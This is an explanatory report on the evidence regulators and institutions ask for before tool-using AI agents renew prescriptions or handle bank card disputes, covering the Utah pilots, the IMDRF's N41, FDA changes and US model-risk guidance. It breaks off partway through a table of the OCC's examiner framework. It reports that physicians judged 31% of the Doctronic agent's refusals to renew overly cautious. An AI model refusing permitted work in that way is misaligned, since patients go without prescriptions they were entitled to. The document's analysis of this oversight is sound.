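# What evidence should be required before tool-using AI agents enter clinical and financial operations

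## What tool-using agents do in hospitals and banks

A tool-using agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that works through a task in several steps and calls other software to read data or take actions. Hospitals, telehealth companies and banks have started to use such agents for jobs with real effects, such as sending a renewed prescription to a pharmacy or putting money into a customer's account. There is no settled view of what evidence should be required before an agent is approved for this work. Medical-device regulators have long distinguished between software that works technically and software whose use achieves its purpose in actual care, and that distinction may help. Banks have routines for checking the quantitative models they rely on. Both approaches were developed for software simpler than an agent.

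### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model a task, instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call by name. The model selects a next step, such as fetching a patient's latest kidney test. The program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which checks it and then calls another tool, finishes the task or hands the case to a person. A simple case might take three turns of the loop, and a messy one might take dozens. The log of these steps is called a trace.

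What an agent can do depends on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts these into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Action tools rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, without knowing whether the tools were then used, and 90% of the downloads were for software development. The figures are therefore weak evidence about hospitals or banks, though Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing area where the stakes could be high.

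Older clinical software mostly produces a single output, such as a summary or the probability of disease from a chest X-ray. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic contrast this with an agent asked to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment, which can retrieve the guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule.

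The difference affects what evidence is needed in two ways. First, a tester can compare a single score with the right answer, but an agent that retrieves an out-of-date test result at its second step may carry the error through to a conclusion that looks sound. Second, a score has no effect until a person acts on it, while an agent with an action tool can act without anyone reviewing its output unless someone adds a review step.

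### Current uses, and how far people supervise them

Clinical operations include renewing prescriptions, ordering and following up on tests, booking appointments, writing notes and deciding on treatment. The best-documented agent is in Utah, where Doctronic launched a service in January 2026 that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient confirms their identity and answers a chatbot's questions about their medicines and health. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the system then verifies the prescription history through a national pharmacy network and checks for interactions and allergies against a commercial drug database. The renewal goes to a pharmacy unless the process finds a problem, in which case the patient goes to a doctor.

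In Doctronic's Utah pilot, a physician at first reviews every prescription renewal before the pharmacist sees it. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs can move to the next phase only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval, and the agent may then send renewals straight to the pharmacist. Doctronic plans to check a 10% sample in that phase, Fierce Healthcare reported in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

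Tool-using agents in hospitals and banks do more than much of the research literature assumes. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2025) sets out four levels for medical language models: informing, organising information, recommending, and acting under supervision. At the highest level, the agent may draft an order but queues it for a person to sign. The scale does not include agents that send orders themselves.

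Other Utah pilots follow the same staged pattern. A second company, Legion Health, has an agent that must hand over at signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, among other triggers. A physician reviews its first 250 requests in advance and must agree with more than 98% of them. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 99% agreement on the next 1,000, which are reviewed afterwards. Nolla Health's system may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, with two physicians approving every prescription in the first stage. To move on, it needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the rules that block a case outright. The agreement threshold is lower for starting a treatment than for continuing one, which is a little odd, although the second reviewer and the hard-stop rule partly compensate.

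In October 2026, Utah approved three more health AI pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

Another design keeps the language model out of the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one such product, UpDoc, in December 2025. According to the consultancy Innolitics in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the model talks to the patient, a fixed protocol of conventional rules determines what happens, and a clinician supervises.

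Financial operations include opening accounts, moving payments, checking for fraud and handling complaints and disputes. Live agents are scarcer here, or at least less visible. Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One's AI stairway to heaven* presents the US bank's Chat Concierge as one of the industry's first examples, with several agents carrying out actions for users. According to The Paypers, Mastercard and Santander completed what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework in March 2026, but one payment shows little more than that the connections work.

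Card disputes are a more ordinary use. When a customer says a payment was wrong or fraudulent, an analyst classifies the case, chases missing evidence and copies notes between systems. Gradient Labs, which sells an agent for this work, estimates that it takes an analyst more than 30 minutes. Vendors disagree about where the agent should stop. Replicant's *Can AI Agents Handle Credit Card Dispute and Fraud Claim Calls?* (2026) describes an agent that takes and files the claim, while bank staff investigate and decide. Lorikeet describes an agent that also checks the claim against eligibility rules and issues a provisional credit, which gives the customer the money back while the investigation continues. These are vendors' accounts of their own products, and a bank may well set tighter limits on the same product.

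### Two examples

A clinic might use an agent to renew prescriptions for people with stable high blood pressure. The agent cannot start a drug or change a dose. When a patient asks for another 90 days of the same tablets, it opens the record, confirms that the drug and dose match the last prescription, and reads the recent blood pressure measurements. It also looks up the latest kidney tests, because some common blood pressure drugs can affect the kidneys or raise potassium to dangerous levels, and runs the medication list through an interaction checker. If everything is within limits, it sends the renewal to the pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a clinician and includes the reason.

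Even this narrow task can go wrong. The last kidney test may be two years old or predate a change of dose. The patient may have started taking ibuprofen, which can interact with these drugs and won't appear on a prescription list unless somebody asked about it. The renewal agent here has access to the patient's existing health record, but granting that access is a choice. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the Doctronic pilot should depend on such access.

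The second example is a bank's dispute agent. A customer reports a card payment she does not recognise. The agent reads the account history, finds the transaction, and applies the bank's rules: whether she reported it in time, whether she has paid this merchant before, and whether the amount is small enough for an automatic credit. It then credits her account or refers the case to an analyst, but it cannot reject a claim. In the United States, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, gives the institution a fixed number of business days to investigate and decide on provisional credit. Lorikeet uses conventional code to calculate those deadlines, much as UpDoc uses a fixed protocol for treatment decisions.

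Both agents finish each case by either acting on it or referring it to a person. Each can therefore err by acting on a case that needed a person or by referring one that did not.

### Intended use and the two kinds of error

Evidence about an agent applies to a particular use of it. The intended use is the stated task, users, population and setting for which a developer offers the evidence. For the renewal agent, it might be renewing unchanged prescriptions for adults with stable high blood pressure, in a clinic whose records the agent can read, with a clinician available for referrals. If the use were extended to all adults with high blood pressure, or the agent lost access to the records, good results from the original setting would no longer be sufficient evidence. Utah's permissions are similarly specific, with each agreement covering one company, one product and one defined set of tasks.

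For a given intended use, two numbers describe how well an agent decides which cases to refer to a person. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing a person that the agent refers. Specificity is the share of cases not needing a person that it correctly handles alone. An unnecessary referral is a false alarm.

The first five months of Doctronic data give a rough illustration. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations; in the rest, the physician wanted more information. Where the system declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called the other 31% overly cautious. Scaled to 1,000 requests, and assuming that the 69% holds for every case the system declined, the numbers come out like this:

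| | Physician saw reason for a doctor to step in | Physician saw no such reason |
|---|---|---|
| System referred | 193 | 87 |
| System recommended renewal | 65 | 655 |

Sensitivity is 193 out of 258, or about 75%, and specificity is 655 out of 742, or about 88%. But when the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of those the agent recommended. Counting only the remaining 3% as misses raises sensitivity to about 90% without any change in the agent's behaviour, so the result depends heavily on whose judgment is treated as correct.

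Other reasons for caution are that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged the renewals on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a question it had failed to ask. The state's office has started an independent review.

The share of referrals that are false alarms also depends on how common real problems are. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 patients with stable blood pressure need a doctor before renewal, and the agent has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 89%. It catches 18 of the 20 and refers about 108 people unnecessarily, so six in seven referrals are false alarms. Clinicians who see that many false alarms may start approving cases without reviewing them properly. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more, which would reduce false alarms but usually lowers sensitivity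 too. A bank faces the same trade-off with its dispute agent, because referring fewer cases saves analysts' time but allows more mistaken credits.

### Evidence before and after release

Test scores, reruns of old cases and closely supervised trials can provide evidence before an agent affects anyone. Some evidence can be gathered only once the agent is in ordinary use, because rare harms show up only in large numbers of cases and because patients, customers and software change. Medical regulators call gathering this later evidence post-market surveillance, and banks call their equivalent ongoing monitoring. How much evidence can wait until after release is unsettled, and the FDA asked for public comment on the question in August 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

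Utah's staged pilots fall somewhere between the two. Real patients receive prescriptions while physicians still check each one, so the state learns about the agent's errors before letting it act alone, but learns less about its benefits. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Under that schedule, the agent could start prescribing a drug group directly based on its agreement with physicians, before anyone knows whether patients take their medicines more reliably.

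### Who decides on deployment

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, and whether software counts as one depends largely on its intended use. Innolitics reads the agency's position as covering any language-model function with a medical purpose. A tool that only writes up consultation notes may not count. States license the people who practise medicine. Doctronic's executives regard their agent as part of medical practice and so a matter for the state, while some experts think it falls under the FDA's authority, as ABC News reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

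That left the decision largely to Utah. The state's AI office needs the signature of the head of the agency that regulates the field, and the two must approve any safety benchmark a company proposes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes how the state has promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. The state medical licensing board had no say at the start. Its head told reporters that members learned of the programme from the news, and 11 of them wrote to ask the state to halt it. The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

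Much operational software, such as an agent that books appointments or gathers documents for a dispute, can go live without a regulator's approval. The vendor chooses the model and builds the product. The hospital or bank decides whether to buy it, which records and accounts to connect, what the agent may do without approval, and who reviews the cases it refers. Bank supervisors examine how a bank manages its models and systems but do not generally license each one, so the bank would normally decide whether to let a dispute agent credit accounts on its own.

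## The three questions medical regulators ask of software

Whoever approves an agent has to decide what its developer should prove first. Medical regulators agreed on an outline for simpler software in 2017, when the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*. The document, commonly called N41, lists three things that a manufacturer should show about any software with a medical purpose. It has no legal force of its own, and each country decides how far to follow it.

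### Association, analysis and clinical use

Under N41, the manufacturer first writes a definition statement covering the software's medical purpose, how serious the patient's condition is and what the software does. The evidence then has to support that statement in three respects.

Valid clinical association means that the software's output has a real connection with the condition. For example, software that detects irregular heart rhythms from digital stethoscope recordings depends on a link between abnormal heart sounds and arrhythmia. The manufacturer can often establish such a link from published studies and professional guidelines. For a new combination of inputs, the manufacturer might have to reanalyse existing data or run a clinical trial. The IMDRF's example is software that adds mood or pollen count to gait and blood pressure to spot early signs of illness.

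Analytical validation, which the IMDRF also calls "technical validation", tests whether the software turns its input into accurate, reliable and precise output. The manufacturer has to show that the software meets its specifications and that the specifications fit what users need, so software that meets a bad specification would still fail. The evidence can come from ordinary software testing, curated databases and previously collected patient data.

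Clinical validation tests whether using the software's output achieves the intended purpose in the target population and in clinical care. The manufacturer doesn't always need a new study. It may rely on existing data from studies of the same intended use, or of a different use if it can justify the extrapolation.

The IMDRF is less clear about what counts as success. Its definition of "clinically meaningful" includes a positive impact on the health of an individual or a population, but also outcomes related to the software's function, such as diagnosis or the prediction of risk. Its suggested measures include sensitivity and specificity, which describe accuracy, and the number needed to treat, which is how many patients a doctor has to treat for one to benefit. A company that shows accurate diagnosis and a company that shows fewer strokes could therefore both say they had done clinical validation,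 despite having very different amounts of evidence.

N41 calls for all three kinds of evidence for every product, whatever its risk. A manufacturer that falls short can collect more data, change the software, or narrow the intended use to what the evidence supports. Narrowing the use probably costs the least. A company with good results only in patients under 65 could offer the software just for those patients at first.

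### Passing one level and failing the next

The stethoscope software shows how a product can meet some of the requirements but not others. Suppose cardiologists accept the link between the sounds and arrhythmia, but background noise makes the software give different answers for two recordings of the same heart. The software has a valid clinical association but fails analytical validation. The developer then fixes the noise problem, and the software gives correct, repeatable answers on a large library of recordings.

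A general practice then runs the software on 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have an arrhythmia. The software has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it raises an alarm for 95% of the patients with an arrhythmia and 10% of those without one.

| | Has arrhythmia | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| No alarm | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 alarms are true, or about 9 in 100. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value:

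positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a heart clinic where 20% of patients have an arrhythmia, the same formula gives about 70 true alarms in 100 for the same software. *Clinical Evidence for IVD Medical Devices*, a 2026 IMDRF draft on laboratory and other diagnostic tests, likewise notes that predictive value is not an intrinsic property of a test. Specificity would have to rise to about 99% for half the alarms in the general practice to be true.

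Whether 9 in 100 is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm, even when the accuracy figures are the same. If the patient gets a cheap heart tracing, the practice might accept that rate, especially since a patient with no alarm has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of having the condition. If the patient starts taking a blood thinner the same day, the rate is far too low, because about 91 of every 100 patients treated would not have the condition.

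Even a tool with a good predictive value can leave patients no better off. A practice may have a six-month wait for heart tracings, or its doctors may have learned to ignore the alarms. Treating arrhythmias that people would never have noticed may also prevent few strokes. To detect these problems, a study has to follow what clinicians do and what happens to patients.

Software can also calculate a score correctly when the score's clinical meaning is unproven. In its *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), the European Union's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, gives the example of an app that scores sleep quality from a phone's motion sensor and microphone. Its maker also claims it can predict whether a breathing machine will help a patient with sleep apnoea. The app might calculate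 the score perfectly, but nobody has firmly established that sleep quality predicts success with the machine. The MDCG would have the maker test that claim on previously collected data. For this reason, it warns against treating the three components as a fixed sequence of steps.

### Where the vocabularies came from, and where they conflict

The IMDRF borrowed the structure from laboratory testing. An appendix to N41 matches its three components to 2012 guidance on in vitro diagnostics, the tests that laboratories run on samples such as blood. Genetic testing had a similar scheme by 1997, when a US task force separated analytic validity (whether the laboratory reads the gene correctly), clinical validity (whether the result is associated with the disease) and clinical utility (whether having the result makes anyone better off). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later built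 its ACCE evaluation framework on the same terms, adding ethical, legal and social questions.

Testing for the APOE gene shows why geneticists wanted separate terms. One variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and a laboratory can detect it almost without error, so the test has high analytic validity. Its clinical validity is modest because many carriers never develop the disease. Its utility depends on what a person can do with the result, and a healthy person may have few ways to act on it.

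N41 has no separate heading for clinical utility. Its definition of clinical validation partly covers utility by mentioning a positive impact on health, but a manufacturer that reads the definition narrowly can leave utility out.

European law has a sharper version of the same problem, because two binding regulations define "clinical performance" differently. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) ties the term to achieving the intended purpose and "thereby leading to a clinical benefit for patients". Under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), it means that results correlate with a particular condition. The MDCG's non-binding guidance gives both definitions without reconciling them. The MDCG also accepts that some software has no benefit measurable in patients, and for those products it looks for predictable, reliable use and good usability.

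Makers of wearable sensors have another scheme, the V3 framework, which Goldsack and colleagues proposed in 2020. Its first step, verification, checks the sensor itself, usually in bench tests. Analytical validation then checks the algorithm that turns the sensor's signal into a measure such as step count, and clinical validation checks whether the measure reflects something meaningful about the patient in a given setting. The framework does not cover whether anyone's health improves.

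| What the evidence shows | N41 | European rules | Genetic testing | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor works | Part of the technical checks | Part of the technical checks | Part of analytic validity | Verification |
| Input becomes the correct output | Analytical or technical validation | Technical performance (MDR), analytical performance (IVDR) | Analytic validity | Analytical validation |
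| The kind of output has a link to the condition | Valid clinical association | Valid clinical association (MDR), scientific validity (IVDR) | Part of clinical validity | Part of clinical validation |
| Results match the condition in the target population | Clinical validation | Clinical performance, IVDR sense | Clinical validity | Clinical validation |
| Using the output helps people | Clinical validation, on a broad reading | Clinical performance, MDR sense | Clinical utility | Outside the framework |

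A vendor that calls its product "clinically validated" could therefore mean either of the last two rows, and a buyer should ask which. The broad reading of N41 is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a product, because a hospital wants to know whether using it will achieve its purpose. On that reading, analytical validity means that the system correctly, reliably and repeatably turns its inputs into the intended output or action. Clinical validity means that using the system achieves the intended purpose in the target population in actual care. "Technical performance" is best kept for how well a system does on defined technical tasks, although European regulators use it as a synonym for analytical validity.

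Real-world validity is the general name for clinical validity and its counterparts outside medicine. A bank's dispute agent has it if customers with good claims get their money back promptly in the bank's real workflow. Banks assess this through their own model validation routines.

### When the output is an action

The IMDRF had in mind software that takes in patient data, runs an algorithm and produces an output such as a conclusion or a measurement, whereas the blood pressure agent produces a prescription at a pharmacy. N41 covers software that treats patients, so it applies to the agent, but each question needs some rewording.

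Valid clinical association here concerns the rule for acting. The tablets are known to lower blood pressure, so the question is whether a clinic can safely renew them for 90 days without seeing the patient, provided that the dose is unchanged, the blood pressure is in range and the kidney test is recent. Guidelines may support parts of the rule, but someone at the clinic or the developer picked the exact limits, such as how recent the kidney test must be, and should be able to defend them. A clinic whose nurses already renew prescriptions under a similar protocol may have useful data.

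Analytical validity covers every step of the agent's task. The agent has to open the right patient's record, find the latest kidney test, read its units correctly, match the drug and dose, and send the prescription only once. A tester who looks only at the final decision would miss an agent that skipped the kidney test and happened to be right. Testers also need to check repeatability, because a language model can respond differently to the same request.

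The correct action is also hard to define. Doctronic's sensitivity in Utah depended on which physicians' judgment was treated as correct. A laboratory can often compare a blood test result with a reference material, but the reference for a prescription renewal is a clinical opinion, so the analytical question involves some clinical judgment from the start.

Clinical validity would mean that patients who use the agent keep their blood pressure under control, with no more kidney damage or dangerous potassium levels than patients who renew through the clinic. The study would have to include the patients the agent refers, because one who runs out of tablets during a six-week wait for an appointment is harmed even if the agent was right to refer them. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) describes this kind of hand-off as one of the riskiest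 moments in health care. Goodman and Morgan also worry that a doctor who only monitors an agent relies on it to recognise its own limits, which they think AI does much less well than passing medical exams.

Utah's thresholds mostly concern analytical validity. When physicians agree with 98% of an agent's decisions, the agent is doing roughly what they would do with the same information. Evidence of clinical validity has to wait for the later phases. That order is defensible for a modest step like renewing an existing prescription, particularly if many patients would otherwise face a gap in treatment, but it would be much harder to defend for an agent that starts new treatments.

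Regulators have dealt with a device similar to the renewal agent, the automated insulin system, in which a model predicts blood glucose and another part of the device uses the prediction to set the dose. The IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), known as N93, contrasts this system with software that looks for cancer in scans. An evaluation of the scan software may concentrate on accuracy, while an evaluation of the insulin system may look more broadly at whether the whole device improves outcomes. The renewal agent belongs in the same category as the insulin system. In its European guidance, the MDCG similarly expects that a prospective study, one that follows patients forward in time, may be necessary when software affects outcomes or decisions about a patient's care.

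Updates are another difficulty, because the MDCG wants manufacturers to consider repeating clinical validation at every release, or to justify not doing so. It lets them validate one module at a time if the modules work independently. Conventional code that checks a kidney result against a limit might qualify, but the language model probably would not. It selects which tools to call and interprets the results, so a new version could change the agent's behaviour at any step.

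N41 also recommends independent review, especially for software that treats or diagnoses serious conditions. Stable high blood pressure could arguably count as serious or non-serious. The reviewer should have had no significant part in developing the software and have nothing to gain from it. Doctronic's own physicians would probably not qualify, which makes Utah's outside review important.

### Adoption and withdrawal in the United States

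The FDA issued N41 as its own guidance on 8 December 2017. According to Citeline's *Next Step In Global Convergence*, the agency had never before tried to adopt an IMDRF document wholesale. In its preface to *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), the FDA wrote that the guidance made no recommendations for specific regulatory situations and did not change current expectations, including those for applications to market a device. The word "require" in the text did not mean an FDA requirement. The agency intended only to consider the principles when it later developed its own approach.

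The FDA withdrew the guidance in early January 2026. The law firm Sheppard Mullin gives the date as 7 January in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), while another firm, Akin Gump, gives it as 6 January. The FDA also loosened its guidance on clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians decide what to do, on 6 January.

A 2016 law excludes decision-support software from regulation as a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and it must work with medical information. It must also support or make recommendations to a health professional, and let that person independently review the basis for its recommendations. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options failed these criteria. It still fails them, but the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option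 is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

At a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff gave examples of software that the agency now treats more leniently. Software may suggest one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. It may also predict the risk of a future heart attack or similar event, but the leniency doesn't cover predictions for the next 24 hours, because a doctor would have too little time to check the reasoning. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA can withdraw this leniency whenever it sees fit, since it has only chosen not to enforce the rules.

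The change does little for an agent that sends prescription renewals itself, because two of the criteria assume that a health professional receives the recommendation and can check it, and nobody does so when an agent acts alone. The guidance doesn't discuss AI, and Covington (2026), also a law firm, lists AI-generated prescription renewals among the products whose regulatory treatment remains uncertain.

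The FDA gave no reason for withdrawing N41 (Akin Gump, *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, 2026). Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that the new decision-support guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and many observers saw the withdrawal as part of the same effort. McCarty's *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (2026) suggests that the FDA may instead have been correcting an ill-advised copy and paste. That seems plausible, because N41's preface told readers not to treat the requirements in the document as binding.

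Critics thought the withdrawal would not reduce developers' work. *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered* (2026) argues that developers still have to validate their products but have lost a shared vocabulary and a defensible reference point, with no replacement and no public consultation. On 31 March, two other FDA centres, which oversee drugs and biological products, asked the public what guidance would help people use digital health technologies in clinical trials. Drug trials and device approvals come under different rules, as the article concedes, but both require someone to show that the software measures what it is supposed to measure.

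The decision-support changes raised more direct safety concerns. Goodman and Morgan expect that many generative AI tools that would probably have needed FDA sign-off could now reach clinics without it. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency had at times been too conservative about low-risk software, but question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington sees no fundamental shift, because most of the earlier policy remains in place.

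The withdrawal changed very little legally, because the guidance had imposed no requirements. But in practice, a hospital that wants to challenge a vendor's claim of clinical validation can no longer point to a current FDA document that defines the term this way, although the agency opened a consultation on evidence for generative AI devices in August 2026.

### What the IMDRF's 2026 drafts keep

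The withdrawal affected only the FDA's version. The IMDRF has continued to build on N41, and two drafts from 2026 keep its main distinctions.

The IMDRF's draft on diagnostic tests, N91, dates from February and replaces the 2012 guidance behind N41's appendix. It keeps scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance as the "three major pillars" of the evidence, but adds that a manufacturer may have to establish the scientific validity of AI itself for a new use. For example, the biology of cancer cells is well known, but whether AI can identify them in place of a pathologist is a separate question. When software finds patterns that even experts cannot verify, and nobody can say what the correct intermediate result is, the manufacturer may put more weight on clinical performance. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that has many acceptable routes to a decision.

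N93, a draft from April, covers AI in medical devices generally and repeats N41's definitions of clinical evaluation and clinical validation. The IMDRF distinguishes between testing whether a model still works on data from outside its training environment and evaluating the entire device with its intended users and workflow. For evaluating the entire device, it lists options ranging from studies of past data to prospective studies in the place of use. The IMDRF says the draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and cautions that generative and autonomous systems may need more than the draft covers.

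The drafts differ on how much an AI system may do alone. N91 states that a qualified professional must always make the final clinical decision. If regulators applied that to prescribing, it would rule out the later phases of Utah's pilots. In N93, the IMDRF allows for devices that trigger treatment without further clinical oversight, and treats that autonomy as one factor in deciding whether a device performs well enough.

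## What bank supervisors ask of models and agents

Bank examiners look at how a bank checked its software, often long after release, because supervisors do not generally license software. For 15 years the main US text on that checking was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 as SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text. Model risk management is how banks validate, approve and monitor the quantitative models they rely on.

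### How banks validate a model

Under the 2011 guidance, a model takes in data, applies statistical, economic or mathematical theory, and produces a quantitative estimate, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. The model may be wrong, or the bank may use a good model for a purpose it doesn't suit. For example, a fraud score built on card payments may predict fraud poorly for bank transfers. Medical regulators tie evidence to an intended use because they have the same concern.

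Validation under SR 11-7 starts with conceptual soundness, meaning that the model's theory, data and assumptions suit its purpose. For a fraud score, a validator would ask why the developers chose those inputs, whether the training data resemble the bank's current customers, and how much the score changes when one input changes slightly.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers and products change. The bank verifies that data arrive complete and that nobody has altered the code without approval. It also does "benchmarking", which here means comparing the model's output with that of another model or data source, not running it on a fixed set of test tasks. Staff overrides are also useful evidence, because a model needs revising if analysts often disregard it and turn out to be right. For a dispute agent, each credit that an analyst reversed would provide the same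 kind of evidence.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what later happened. The best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that played no part in building the model. Suppose a model estimates that a bank's daily trading loss will exceed $10 million on 1% of days. The bank should then expect 2.5 such days in 250 trading days. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, set out a test for this in 1996. Up to four such days raise no concern, five to nine bring closer scrutiny, and ten or more count as strong evidence that the model is wrong.

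Even this test is fairly weak. If the days are independent, a correct model has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches in a year. A model whose true breach rate is 2%, double what it should be, still has about a 44% chance of four or fewer. So a year of daily results catches gross errors but misses many moderate ones, even though everyone agrees on what the model predicted and what the loss was. A dispute agent makes no numerical forecast, so the bank can't back-test it until someone decides which later event would show that a credit was right.

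SR 11-7 also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model and are free to object to it. These reviewers need the right incentives, enough competence, and enough influence to get the model changed. The requirement for influence goes further than the independent review that N41 recommends for medical software. A validator who finds a serious fault in a dispute agent does not provide effective challenge if the head of operations can simply overrule the finding.

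### The April 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2 and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and governance, and still discusses models that banks buy from vendors. But it narrows the definition of a "model" to a *complex* quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates, leaving out simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology is novel and changing quickly.

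The main US guidance on validation covers any conventional fraud score the dispute agent consults. It does not cover the code that calculates deadlines and checks the amount, because that code is rule-based. It also does not cover the language model that reads the claim and chooses what to do next, even though the model is the hardest component to predict.

This gap existed in part under the 2011 definition, which also required a quantitative output. But a 2021 OCC handbook for examiners addressed it. The handbook said that the checks on an AI system should match the risk of the job it supports, whether or not the bank called the system a model. The April bulletin rescinded that handbook.

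The revised guidance also has little force. The OCC states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) has the same sentence but specifies non-compliance "alone". The FDIC's wording probably describes practice better, because a bank whose poor validation led to large losses or broken laws could still expect criticism for those outcomes.

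Examiners now have less room to object before a loss occurs. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards that direct them towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation. The OCC will issue a "matter requiring attention", its formal notice that a bank has to fix something, only when the bank's conduct meets a listed standard, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. Missing test records for an agent look like a documentation problem until money is lost. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to scrap the limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

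In April the agencies also promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. In May the law firm Goodwin took this as a sign that formal guidance was coming, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). It also quoted an OCC report that listed "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the problems with advanced AI. There is no sign that the agencies had published the request by early December.

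None of this releases banks from their general duty to operate safely and lawfully. Stanley (2026) makes that argument to bankers in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners already have usable tools for making sure these systems operate safely. Both are probably right about the law, but a bank can't work out from a general duty of safety how many test cases to run.

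### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. The title comes from an executive order of autumn 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In the OCC's usage, the new term means everything the law previously called AI, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it includes even a bank's simplest chatbot and is not limited to systems that outthink people. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a human reviewed and approved it.

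The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. It creates no requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will presumably still read it closely, because it guides examiners' reviews. In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, advises banks to document what their AI tools are allowed to do, which customer data they can reach and who can shut them down, especially when agents can change accounts or make transactions.

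The OCC groups 16 components under six pillars. The right-hand column here applies each pillar to the dispute agent.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | It may issue credits up to a set amount but may not reject a claim |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | The bank pays a false claim, or a customer with a good claim goes short |
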